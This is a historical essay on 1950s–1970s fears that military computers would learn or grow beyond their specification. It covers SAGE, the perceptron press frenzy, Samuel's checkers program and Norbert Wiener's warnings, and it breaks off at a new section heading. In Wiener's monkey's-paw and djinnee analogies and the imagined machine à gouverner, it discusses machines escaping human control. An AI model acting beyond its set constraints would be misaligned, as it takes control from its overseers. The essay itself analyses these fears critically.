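# Early fears that Cold War defence computers would improve themselves beyond their design, 1950s to 1970s

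## Defence computers and learning programs in the early Cold War

From the early 1950s the United States used electronic computers in air defence, and later in missile warning and the command of nuclear weapons. Some of these were the largest computers of their day. In the same years a few laboratories began to write learning programs, which change their own stored values through experience and so change how they behave. Some scientists, journalists and novelists connected the two developments and warned that a military machine might learn, redesign itself or grow in ways that nobody had planned.

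Most of these warnings, which run from the 1950s into the 1970s, were about learning machines that somebody might one day give military work, not about a working defence computer that had improved itself. The difference is clearer when we look at what a defence computer did. SAGE is the natural example because most later American command systems descended from it.

### The SAGE network

SAGE, short for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of radars, computers and operators that guarded North America against Soviet bombers. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), inspected an American radar station and found equipment left over from the Second World War. The Air Force put him in charge of a committee, which proposed many closely spaced radars feeding one central computer.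 Valley found the computer, Whirlwind, at MIT. Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT centre that grew out of the committee's work, says in its own history that the Office of Naval Research had been funding Whirlwind to run a flight simulator and was about to drop the project. In September 1950 a radar sent its readings of a passing aircraft down a telephone line to Whirlwind, which displayed the result on its screen.

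The finished system did the same thing on a continental scale. Radars on land, ships, aircraft and offshore platforms sent their readings to a "direction center", a concrete blockhouse responsible for one sector. The computer there converted the readings to a single set of coordinates, followed each aircraft as a track and drew the tracks on the operators' screens. Operators checked unknown tracks and decided which were hostile. A senior officer assigned each hostile track to a weapons director, who chose the weapon and handed the job to an intercept director. The computer worked out the interceptor's course, sent guidance as the target moved and afterwards guided the interceptor home.

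*A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, a late-1950s paper by three of SAGE's builders, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, describes two identical computers at each center, one working and one on standby. The system's racks held almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. More than a hundred Air Force officers and airmen ran the sector, most of them at consoles. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, an operator could point a light gun at an aircraft on the screen and assign it an identification number. The three builders left "tactical judgments", meaning identifying aircraft and committing weapons, to people. They also thought that people recognised certain patterns faster, and with more understanding, than any computer they had.

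At a public lecture transcribed in the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), someone asked whether SAGE could launch a weapon without human intervention. Les Earnest, who had worked on connecting weapons to the system, answered that a launch always took two levels of people. The historian Paul Edwards added that the designers had contemplated automatic launch. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who knew the air defence work well, wrote in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that the builders of "semi-automatic" systems in general had set out to make them fully automatic and fallen short, so the operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. His remark and Edwards's both suggest that human control in SAGE owed something to the limits of the machine as well as to principle, but neither is evidence that anyone built an automatic launch mode.

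SAGE was enormous, but sources disagree about its exact size. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, found that the Air Force planned 46 direction centers in 1955 but completed 22. Lincoln Laboratory counts 24, plus three "combat centers" that each commanded several sectors. IBM, which built the computers, counts 27 centers and 56 machines, at a total cost of around $8 billion. Some of the disagreement probably comes from combat centers that shared a site with a direction center. By the time the network was complete, in 1963, long-range missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, and the Air Force had already begun closing sites. The last centers operated until 1983 or the start of 1984.

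It might not have stopped many bombers either. Earnest recalled asking a colleague in his first week what the system did if an enemy jammed the radars, and being told that they shut down.

The idea still spread. The Air Force began nearly two dozen computerised command systems in the late 1950s, by Volmar's count. Edwards, in the 1998 lecture, named the Strategic Air Command's control system and the World-Wide Military Command and Control System among the descendants. Earnest blamed the spread on the display rooms, whose dim light and glowing blue consoles impressed visiting officers and congressmen. He thought very few of the successors worked. Missile warning systems became a separate branch and had their own false alarms.

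### Stored programs and the Lovelace objection

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory as numbers, much like its data. Engineers can therefore give the machine a new job by loading new numbers, without rewiring anything. A program can also, in principle, overwrite instructions, including its own, and self-alteration in software depends on this ability.

SAGE's design gave its programs very little scope to change themselves. The main memory held only 8,192 words, so the air-defence program of 75,000 instructions was stored on magnetic drums, along with tables of data about aircraft, weapons and weather. A short control program copied a block of instructions and the tables it needed into main memory and ran the block. It then returned the tables to the drum, "but never programs", as Everett and colleagues put it. The tables changed every few seconds as aircraft moved, while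 the master copy of the instructions stayed as the programmers had left it. If a fault had altered a routine in main memory, the next copy from the drum would have erased the change. *SAGE System*, an undated technical description, lists 35 functional programs, which ran one after another under an executive program.

Everett and his co-authors called the system "self-correcting", meaning that the computer repeated most calculations in a feedback loop, so a momentary error in one pass usually vanished in the next. This was less than the phrase suggests, because fresh radar data improves a tracking routine's estimate of where the bomber is without making the routine any better at tracking.

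A learning program has one rule for computing an answer from stored numbers and another for changing those numbers according to how the answers turn out. For example, a program might separate radar echoes of aircraft from those of birds. It measures the size, speed and steadiness of each echo, multiplies each measurement by a stored weight, adds the results and answers "aircraft" if the total passes some threshold. When the answer is wrong, the second rule raises or lowers the weights slightly. Over a few thousand echoes, the weights change while the instructions stay the same. Even a programmer who knows every line may therefore have to run the program to find out how it will classify the next echo. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine for sorting patterns, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program both relied on adjustable weights of this sort.

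This complicates an old reassurance about computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing discussed the claim in 1950 and named it after her, and it is still called the Lovelace objection. It is almost literally true of SAGE. It is also true of a learning program if its orders are taken to be the two rules. But then it is little help in predicting how the program will behave after training, which is presumably what an officer relying on it would want to know.

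Licklider made a similar observation about ordinary computers, but as a complaint. Their programmers had to foresee every alternative, and if an unforeseen one came up, the whole process halted until somebody extended the program. Halting like this is a serious defect in a machine that is supposed to help fight a war.

### Why the military paid for learning research

Licklider's examples help explain the military interest. He imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the computing service of the day. The commander would state the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and receive a 20-foot sheet of paper the following week. The battle would be over before the second step of planning had begun. Licklider thought a commander could not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. He also pointed out that unlikely events, taken together, are often too probable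 to ignore, and that handling them was one of the operator's most important jobs.

Fixed programs were poor at the work that SAGE left to its operators, such as recognising patterns and coping with surprises. Machines that learned from examples, or found their own way to a goal, offered a way to automate some of this work. Some of the vocabulary for describing such machines was in use from the start. When Edwards shared the declassified 1950 report of Valley's committee with other historians of computing, he noted its "organism/machine metaphors" and its debt to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Describing an air defence network as an organism makes learning seem a natural requirement, though it falls well short of predicting that the network will grow.

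Several defence offices funded this research. The Office of Naval Research, which had funded Whirlwind, also backed the perceptron. The Air Force supported "bionics", the attempt to model machines on living things, including their nervous systems. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's office for long-range research, put Licklider in charge of its computing programme in 1962.

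The history of Whirlwind, though it was not a learning machine, shows how this patronage worked. For the 1949 fiscal year MIT asked the Navy for $1.5 million, which Edwards, in the Computer Museum History Center's transcript, put at about 80 per cent of the naval office's mathematics budget. It got $1.2 million. The machine was still intended for a flight simulator. When the Navy lost patience, Jay Forrester, who led the project, looked for other uses, and he already had reports about computers in naval warfare. Within about two years the machine was processing radar data for the Air Force. Anyone who worried about how a laboratory's learning machine might be used therefore had a recent precedent of a research machine being given a military job that its first sponsor had not funded it to do.

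Licklider reported that a study group looking at the Air Force's future research needs had estimated it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving "of military significance". He concluded that this left five years to develop his own proposal, a close partnership between people and computers, and fifteen years to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

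The estimate is second-hand, and Licklider gave none of the group's reasoning. It also suited his argument, since he wanted a long interval in which the partnership would be worth building. It is still useful evidence of what a reader of the engineering literature could find in 1960. People close to the Air Force treated independent machine thinking as a research development whose date could be forecast. Licklider conceded, without any sign of alarm, that machines would dominate in the distant future, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

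### Three meanings of growing beyond the specification

A specification is the written or intended account of what a system should do. Warnings that a computer would grow beyond its specification could mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A program might learn to do a task, such as playing a game or sorting images, better than the programmer who specified how it learns. This requires changing only the program's stored values, not its instructions, and the improvement may be limited to one narrow task. It was the most realistic of the three possibilities in the 1950s, because small learning programs already existed.

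A machine might instead redesign itself or design a better successor. It would then be changing how it works, and perhaps also how it makes further changes. Licklider came near this idea when he discussed "self-organizing" programs, which people would give a goal instead of a list of steps. He expected that computers would eventually "devise and simplify their own procedures" for reaching such goals, within strategies that people had laid down. He wrote that the results so far amounted to a demonstration in principle. Finding a shorter procedure for a set problem is also still far from designing a new machine.

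The remaining possibility is growth by patches. Programmers correct and extend a system for years until nobody understands the whole. No learning is necessary, and the people doing the work cause all of the growth. SAGE offers real evidence of the conditions for this. The test program of 1955 had 25,000 instructions, according to Lincoln Laboratory. By Edwards's figures, the first operational version, three years later, ran to about a quarter of a million lines, and some of the spin-offs reached a million in the early 1960s. (The figure of 75,000 instructions covers the air-defence program alone; much of the rest of the code probably served to build and test it.)

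James Wong, one of the programmers, described in the Computer Museum History Center's transcript how the software was written and changed. The requirements were vague and incomplete, three programmers could read them in three ways, and secrecy made the documents hard to get. Software, he said, was "never finished". Programmers at a site could make an emergency repair, but they could not change the master tape. They sent the change back, and others merged it into a new version for every site, which often came many months after the last one. This procedure kept people in charge of each change, but it is less clear whether any one of them could still understand all the changes together. Earnest told of a maintenance crew that found a dead tube the diagnostic tests had missed. An earlier redesign had cut it out of every circuit.

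Earnest also complained that SAGE had no performance requirements as an air defence system, because nobody had specified what sort of bomber attack it had to meet. A specification that loose makes it hard to tell when a system has grown beyond it.

Complicated machines can also surprise their makers without improving themselves. Earnest led the team that checked the safety of Bomarc, a nuclear-armed anti-aircraft missile under SAGE control. If both telephone lines to a launch site failed, a simple switching box there, which had no capacity to learn, amplified the noise and turned it into random digits. One of his engineers calculated that these would produce a firing command by chance in a little over two minutes. A launch also required a direction, a speed and an altitude within a set time, so the missile would almost certainly rise into position and then abort. According to Earnest, one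 did this near Washington two weeks after his report came out. He was telling the story forty years later, to a laughing audience, and may have embellished the details.

No statement was found in which SAGE's builders or operators suggested that the system might improve itself. Everett and his co-authors wrote about speed, displays and reliability, and the veterans talked in 1998 about jamming, late schedules and bad specifications. Their recollections cover only a small part of the record, and someone may have made such a remark in a memo or in conversation. Wong came closest to finding the machine uncanny. He said that, walking among the cabinets, "you're part of the computer, and the computer is part of you", but he was describing awe and some affection.

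Some in the Air Force distrusted SAGE for other reasons. Rozee (2015), in *The Air Force Goes Digital*, a senior thesis on how MIT won the generals over, found that many of them would have preferred a rival system from the University of Michigan, which updated the existing radar defences with analog equipment. They doubted an expensive, untested digital computer and disliked how it fitted with their ways of commanding. Many were former bomber pilots who saw little point in spending the money on defence.

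## The Navy's perceptron and its press conference, 1958

On 7 July 1958 the Office of Naval Research showed reporters in Washington a computer program that could learn. Frank Rosenblatt, a 29-year-old psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had developed it, and the Navy had been funding his "perceptron" for a year. Nobody had yet built a perceptron, so Rosenblatt used an IBM 704, a large general-purpose computer, to simulate one.

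The program had to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, and it succeeded after about 50 trials, according to the figure usually given. *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book of poems made partly from the press coverage, adds that the marks were squares and that the computer was the Weather Bureau's $2,000,000 machine. A programmer could have written instructions for the same task in an afternoon, but the demonstration was meant to show that the program could learn it without them.

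The *New York Times* ran the story the next day on page 25. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), a history of the perceptron on a personal website, the headline was "New Navy Device Learns by Doing", and the report said the machine would see, write, walk and talk, and also "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". On its face, this was a claim by the machine's military sponsor, and knowing how the machine worked helps in judging whether anybody meant it.

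### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt (1958) set out the design that summer in *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, an article for his laboratory's magazine. Sensors pick up light and dark. Each sensor connects to one or more "association units" chosen at random, and an association unit switches on when it receives enough signal. The strength of the signal it sends depends on an adjustable weight, which Rosenblatt called its value. The active units send their signals to a response unit, which switches to 1 or 0 depending on the totals it receives. The experimenter might let 1 stand for a square and 0 for a circle. Only the weights change with experience, and the wiring is fixed.

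Rosenblatt counted the random wiring as an advantage. He wrote that the perceptron was "not built to rigid logical specifications", so the failure of a single unit was unlikely to stop it. The designer chose a few statistical parameters and could take the connections from a table of random numbers. No one could recover the original pictures from the machine's memory with certainty. In a limited sense, the perceptron went beyond its specification from the start, because its designers never specified what each unit would come to respond to.

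### A worked example

The rule in modern textbooks changes the weights only after a mistake. Suppose a perceptron has three association units, A, B and C, each with a weight of 0. For every card, it adds the weights of the units that the card switches on. A total above 0 gives the output "left" and any other total gives "right". If a left card produces "right", the weight of every active unit goes up by 1, and if a right card produces "left", it goes down by 1.

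| Card | Active units | Total | Output | New weights (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A and B | 0 | "right", wrong | 1, 1, 0 |
| Right | B and C | 1 | "left", wrong | 1, 0, −1 |
| Left | A and C | 0 | "right", wrong | 2, 0, 0 |

With the final weights, the three cards give totals of 2, 0 and 2, and all the outputs are correct. Unit A, which responds only to left cards, ends up with all the weight, while B and C, which respond to both sorts of card, end up with none. The machine reached these weights without anyone identifying A as the useful unit. But it has learned only from these examples, so it would still output "right" for a new left card that switched on B alone, and would need another correction.

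If some set of weights sorts every card correctly, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) treats such convergence theorems at length. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron*, a chapter of a web book, credits the mathematician Albert Novikoff with a tighter proof in the same year.

The scheme in Rosenblatt's 1958 article differed in that it took no account of errors. He divided the association units into two sets, one for each response, and the set with the stronger total signal determined the output. Units gained value whenever they were active. The response that occurred also sent a signal back to its own set, which in his example doubled those units' activity, so they gained faster. If a card switches on three units in each set and each would ordinarily gain 1, the set for the response that occurred gains 6 in all and the other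 gains 3. During training the experimenter forced the correct response, so the correct set got the larger gain whether or not the machine would have been right by itself.

Rosenblatt calculated that with 100 units in each set, and 100 squares and 100 circles for training, the machine should be right 92 per cent of the time on a shape it had seen before and 85 per cent on a new one. With unlimited training both rates would approach 88.7 per cent, and larger machines would do better. He reported that simulations on the IBM 704 had confirmed all the main predictions.

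Left to itself, however, this perceptron drifted towards giving the same response to every input. To correct this, Rosenblatt let every value decay at a rate proportional to its size. He stated a theorem that a perceptron with this change would divide its surroundings into classes of similar things without anyone supplying the right answers. On this basis, he wrote of a machine that could form concepts "in the absence of any human training or control". In context, the phrase means that nobody labels the pictures, but a newspaper reader could easily take it to mean something more alarming.

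The program in Washington may have been of this untrained kind. One of Dobson and Mosteirin's poems, made by rearranging an unnamed press piece about sorting the cards, contains the words "it was not told". This is weak evidence because the words have been rearranged, and Rosenblatt wrote in his article that the simulation of the untrained version had only just come into operation that summer.

### What it cannot learn

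A machine that only adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot make some simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two lights is on. Let the lights have weights *a* and *b*, and let the machine output "yes" whenever the total for the lights that are on is above a threshold *t*. With both lights off, the total is 0 and the output must be "no", so *t* cannot be below 0. Either light alone must produce "yes", so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t*, so the machine wrongly outputs "yes" when both lights are on. Training cannot fix this, because no choice of weights and threshold gives the right output in all four cases.

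A perceptron could solve the problem if one of its association units happened to switch on only when both lights were on. That unit could take a weight of −2 and cancel the other two weights of 1. But a perceptron that lacks such a unit cannot make one. The MIT artificial intelligence researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much deeper results about these limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. For example, if each association unit receives input from only a small patch of a picture, no set of weights will enable the machine to detect whether a figure is all in one piece.

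A perceptron could therefore get better at a task somebody had set it, up to a limit fixed by its wiring. It could not add units, rewire itself or adopt a better learning rule. This kind of learning was the narrowest form of the growth that people feared in computers. Rosenblatt considered going further in a short chapter near the end of his 1962 book, on "variable-structure perceptrons" whose connections would themselves change, but he placed it in the part on problems for future study.

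### Which claims were Rosenblatt's

In his article, Rosenblatt announced that readers were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings without human training. In principle, he wrote, it could read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. Later it might translate speech into speech or writing in another language, prepare abstracts for libraries, and help to fly and land aircraft. It might also travel on a spacecraft and describe what it found. The *Times* report's claims about seeing, talking and writing therefore all have some basis in what he published.

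The article does not mention walking, reproduction or consciousness. It does not mention weapons either, although Rosenblatt listed "types of aircraft" among the patterns a perceptron could distinguish, and the magazine's note on the author mentions his earlier work on weapon control systems. Rosenblatt ended by warning that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation and that practical applications should not be expected in the immediate future.

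Rosenblatt probably went further in conversation. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reports him as claiming that one could build brains able to "reproduce themselves on an assembly line" and conscious of their existence. *Frank Rosenblatt*, a biographical page on a personal website, notes that the coverage dropped the qualifiers "in principle" and "possible". Most likely, Rosenblatt described a remote possibility and a reporter turned it into something the Navy expected. Without a transcript, we cannot rule out that a naval official encouraged this.

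A machine that copied itself on an assembly line would multiply, but the copies would not necessarily be better than the original. None of these accounts reports Rosenblatt or the Navy claiming that each generation would improve on the last.

The Navy made a firmer commitment to a much smaller goal. It would build a first "thinking machine" in about a year at an estimated cost of $100,000, according to Visionary Marketing (2024), a marketing blog that retells the *Times* story. The timing matches Rosenblatt's article, which scheduled a working model for completion within the next year.

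By the autumn the Navy was presenting the perceptron more cautiously. In October the Office of Naval Research printed a revised version of Rosenblatt's article in its own magazine. The revision no longer announced the machine's birth. It said that the perceptron "now exists only in concept", that a working model was "hoped" for in the reasonably near future, and that simulations confirmed "virtually" all the main predictions, where the earlier version had said all of them. It now described the applications as "fun to speculate" about. Rosenblatt also conceded that a perceptron which learned only what an experimenter taught it would be no more than "a particularly versatile recording device". The newspaper stories may have prompted the change of tone, though an editor might have asked for it anyway. The revision still claimed that the machine could organise its surroundings without human training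 or control.

### Frankenstein in the newspapers

Other headlines were less restrained than the first one in the *Times*. The most lurid, recorded by Rosenblatt, was "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", from a paper in Tulsa, Oklahoma. It is probably two lines of a headline run together, since read literally it makes the robot the monster's designer. Two of Dobson and Mosteirin's poems, "Shades of Frankenstein!" and "Device Expected to 'Think'", seem to take their titles from newspapers too. On 13 July the *Times* followed with "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*.

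The words that Dobson and Mosteirin took from the "Shades of Frankenstein!" story are mostly about usefulness, although the headlines' allusion to Frankenstein's monster, which escapes its maker's control, looks like evidence of the fear that a military machine would outgrow its purpose. They mention the defence of the Western world and telling airplanes from missiles, bombers from fighters, Wagner from Mozart and a beagle from a collie. They also include the admission that "the robot has yet to be built". Nothing in them suggests that the machine would redesign itself. The poets chose and rearranged the words, so the tone of the original is uncertain. Still, a reader in 1958 could easily see where such a machine might be used, because identifying aircraft was one of the jobs that SAGE left to its operators.

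In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, dated March 1961, Rosenblatt compared the press covering the perceptron to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and said that such headlines had hardly inspired scientific confidence. But he was not always careful himself. In December 1958 he told the *New Yorker* that a colleague disapproved of loose talk about mechanical brains. He then defended the phrase, saying that a self-organising system was "precisely what any brain is", as quoted in *frank rosenblatt in passing the rebirth of the mimetic impulse*, a review of Dobson and Mosteirin's book. When the magazine asked what the perceptron could not do, he named love, hope and despair, or in short, human nature.

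### What other researchers objected to

Scientists who objected to the perceptron complained of exaggeration, not danger. Rosenblatt explained the hostility his programme had met since 1957 in three ways. He admitted that his early reports had lacked mathematical rigour, blamed the press coverage, and thought critics had mistaken the purpose of the work. He was mainly trying to build a simplified model of the brain whose behaviour people could analyse, though engineers were free to borrow its principles for pattern recognisers.

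The third reason fits the psychological side of Rosenblatt's work better than it fits the publicity of 1958, which focused on what the machine might do. He also referred readers to Minsky's survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 1961, as an "entertaining statement of the views of the loyal opposition". This is Rosenblatt's account of his opponents, who might have put their case differently. Minsky and others preferred "symbolic" artificial intelligence, in which a programmer writes out facts and rules and the program reasons with them.

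In 1960, Rosenblatt declined to predict that a machine would learn better than people do. Asked about the perceptron, he said that whether a better mode of learning than the human one existed was "in a sense an empirical question", which he did not yet feel able to answer (reprinted in Dobson and Mosteirin). He was interested in how networks of simple units behaved, including those in living brains.

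### The Mark I

The laboratory built its first hardware perceptron, the Mark I, between about 1958 and 1960, and showed it to the public on 23 June 1960. The machine took about twice as long as the press had been told to expect. The Navy was the main sponsor, and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center helped develop it.

The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a machine that needed a lot of attention. The operator put a pattern under floodlights in front of a camera with a grid of 400 photocells. Plugboards linked the photocells to 512 association units and up to eight response units. Small electric motors adjusted the stored values. To erase what the machine had learned, the operator turned a switch, waited about ten minutes until the motors fell silent, then turned it again and waited about ten minutes more.

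The operator could train the Mark I in several ways. In forced learning, the operator used switches to impose the right response, much as in Rosenblatt's scheme of 1958. In error correction, the operator set the reinforcement to negative, presumably so that a wrong response weakened the units that had produced it. The machine could also sort patterns into classes of its own, which the manual called spontaneous learning. A lamp marked "hold value" showed when the memory was locked. Nothing in front of the camera could then change what the machine had learned, so it learned only when someone allowed it to.

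The Mark I did learn to tell simple shapes apart. *The machine that learned too early* gives its accuracy as 99.8 per cent for squares and circles and 100 per cent for squares and diamonds. After 20 training examples, it could also separate the letters X and E without a mistake. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with what Rosenblatt had predicted for a large perceptron on simple shapes. The letter task was much easier than reading, because the machine only had to choose between two letters that look very different.

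Film from the mid-1960s shows a harder test. Smithsonian magazine describes a researcher projecting slides of faces and telling the machine whether it had correctly identified each one as a man or a woman. The machine classified George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman, apparently because of his hair, and the researcher pressed the switch for "wrong".

At least one group at the Cornell laboratory looked for a military use. Dobson and Mosteirin reproduce a drawing from a 1960 report by Albert Murray on whether perceptrons could interpret photographs, and their poem on the subject mentions surveillance, reconnaissance and military targets. Finding targets in aerial photographs would have been a real military use for a learning machine, but a feasibility report doesn't show that such a system entered service.

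### What became of the programme

Rosenblatt's research moved towards larger networks and biology. By July 1963 he was directing a programme at Cornell University whose reports covered biological memory and four-layer perceptrons, the subject of Kesten's *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons* (1963). He later tried to transfer learned behaviour between rats by injecting brain extracts.

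Perceptron research lost ground to symbolic artificial intelligence during the 1960s. The usual explanation is that Minsky and Papert's book proved the approach hopeless. According to 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, there was also a practical difficulty. Networks with several adjustable layers could in principle overcome the limits of a single layer, but they were hard to train, and almost 25 years passed before researchers accepted them again.

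Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputed the simple version of this story. He argued that researchers at the time could read the mathematical results in several ways, and that the verdict against neural networks became official as symbolic artificial intelligence gained institutions, money and authority. Military funding probably mattered too. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* cites Marvin Denicoff, who directed information sciences at the Office of Naval Research, as saying that the Navy's support for Rosenblatt was small compared with ARPA's spending on the symbolic approach. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert admitted that he was not a neutral observer and called the standard account a "romantic story" with fairy-tale resonances.

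Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in Chesapeake Bay on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday. The Mark I had been in the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History since 1967, according to Lehigh University's exhibition page on his book *Principles of Neurodynamics*. Another of his laboratory's experimental perceptrons ended up in a barn outside Ithaca. David Tank, then a physics student at Cornell, saw it there later in the 1970s and remembered a mass of tubes and wires gathering dust.

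## Norbert Wiener's warning about learning machines in war, and the replies, 1959 to 1964

On 27 December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, told a scientific meeting in Chicago that learning machines might one day decide when to start a "push-button war", then a phrase for nuclear war fought with automatic or remotely triggered weapons. *Time* magazine reported the lecture, and *Science* printed a version of it on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener's main evidence that machines could outdo their makers was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The paper did not mention the perceptron.

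### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel had worked on machine learning in his spare time for some years before he published his results in July 1959. He saw two approaches. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, much as Rosenblatt was doing, but Samuel thought this was a long way from producing practical devices. The other was to write a program that could learn only one thing. The programmer would have to start again for each new task, but this method already worked on the IBM 704, the model of computer Rosenblatt had used for his simulations.

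Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that the program chose its moves by looking ahead. It worked out its own legal moves, the opponent's possible replies and so on, usually at least three moves ahead, and scored each board it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program, and played the move with the best result. Choosing a move usually took about 30 seconds.

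The score was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Each feature compared the two sides, for instance on freedom to move or control of the centre. The learning version used 16 features at a time from a list of 38. It also counted the difference in pieces, which Samuel treated separately because it helped to define the task.

Samuel needed a way to improve the weights during a game, before anyone knew who would win. He relied on the fact that a score found by looking several moves ahead is usually more reliable than a score for the board as it stands, even if both come from the same imperfect formula. At each turn the program compared the score it had given the board on its previous move with the score it now got by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference "delta". A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been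 too low, so the features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less. A negative delta suggested the opposite.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are only two features, mobility and control of the centre, and each has a weight of 2. The program is ahead by 2 on mobility and behind by 1 in the centre, so it scores the board at 4 − 2 = 2. A move later, it looks ahead and gets 5. Delta is 3, so mobility should count for more and the centre for less. If the weights change to 3 and 1, the original board scores 6 − 1 = 5, which matches the look-ahead score.

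The new weights can also change what the program does. In the table below, board A is the one just described, and board B is another that the program might aim for.

| Board | Mobility | Centre | Score with weights 2 and 2 | Score with weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 0 | +2 | 4 | 2 |

The program would rank B above A before the change and A above B afterwards. Samuel never specified the new ranking. It follows from his formula, his rule for changing the weights and the game the program happened to play.

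The real program adjusted its weights less directly. It kept a running record of how well each feature's contribution had agreed with delta, gave the largest weight to the feature with the best record and scaled the others accordingly. If a feature's record turned negative, the program reversed the sign of that feature's weight. After each move, it gave a mark to the feature with the worst record. A feature with eight marks usually went to the bottom of a reserve list, and another took its place.

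The program also practised against itself, as two players Samuel named Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. Beta received Alpha's formula whenever Alpha won. Each loss gave Alpha a black mark, and after three of these the program usually cut Alpha's largest weight to zero. This drastic change was meant to free Alpha from formulas that were far from the best but that no small change would improve. Samuel could also stop the process and restore an earlier version by hand.

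### How soon the program beat its author

Samuel wrote that in "8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time" a computer could learn to play better than the person who had programmed it. Wiener put the time at 10 to 20 hours without giving a source. He may have been relying on conversation or counting the training differently. Samuel's lower figure would have supported Wiener's argument slightly better, since Wiener was worried about how quickly such machines could change.

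More importantly, Samuel was not a strong player. Wiener reported in his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* that Samuel admitted this, and that Samuel was able to beat the program again after some further instruction and practice. Another version of the program learned by storing some 53,000 board positions with their scores. Samuel called it a "better-than-average novice" and "definitely not" an expert.

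The program later gained a much greater reputation. University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who worked on Chinook, a stronger checkers program. In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM's *Research News* called one of the country's foremost players. Schaeffer found nothing in Nealey's tournament record to support this, and Chinook's analysis showed that Nealey had turned a drawn position into a lost one with a single move. Samuel's program then made a bad mistake, which Nealey failed to exploit. Nealey won a rematch by one game to none, with five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players contesting the world championship. Samuel conceded in his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that it still could not outplay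 masters.

The evidence available in 1959 showed that a program could learn, within a day, to beat the amateur player who had written it. This was a real achievement, but the program improved at only one board game, and its instructions stayed the same.

### Wiener's warnings before 1959

Wiener had been worrying about game-playing machines and war for about a decade. During the Second World War he worked on predicting aircraft paths for anti-aircraft guns. Afterwards he openly refused to do any more military work, and according to the historian Steve Heims, most of Wiener's scientific colleagues regarded him as an eccentric at best.

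Wiener wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) for general readers and reorganised it for a second edition in 1954. That edition discusses a chess-playing machine proposed by Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Shannon had suggested that it might be a first step towards a machine that could evaluate military situations and find the best move. Wiener called this "a most imminent and dangerous contingency". He thought it was still too early to design a chess machine that learned, but probably not for much longer.

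Wiener also pointed out that the designer of a learning machine has to decide what it may not change. A chess machine can alter only its tactics if the rules of chess are built in as fixed constraints, but without those constraints, he wrote, it might change "without notice" into a machine that did something else altogether. This was one of his clearest statements of how a machine might grow beyond its specification and how to prevent it.

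At this stage Wiener feared the people who would use the machines more than the machines themselves. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had reviewed his earlier book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948 and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a computer that would predict human behaviour and make political decisions. Wiener answered that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that some group might use it to control everyone else, or that governments might start treating people as mechanically as a machine would.

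Even so, Wiener ended the chapter with two stories. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for money on a talisman and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman opens a bottle and releases an angry djinnee. Wiener likened the monkey's paw to a machine that could not learn, because such a machine would follow its instructions completely literally. He likened the djinnee to a machine that could learn, which would be under no obligation to make decisions that people would accept.

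By 1960 Wiener had dropped this distinction and treated both stories as warnings about literal-mindedness. In *God and Golem* he expected automatic devices to be literal-minded, especially when they could learn. This made his case stronger, because a sceptic can reasonably ask where a machine would get wishes of its own, as a djinnee has, but a machine can follow instructions to the letter without wanting anything.

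### The argument of 1960

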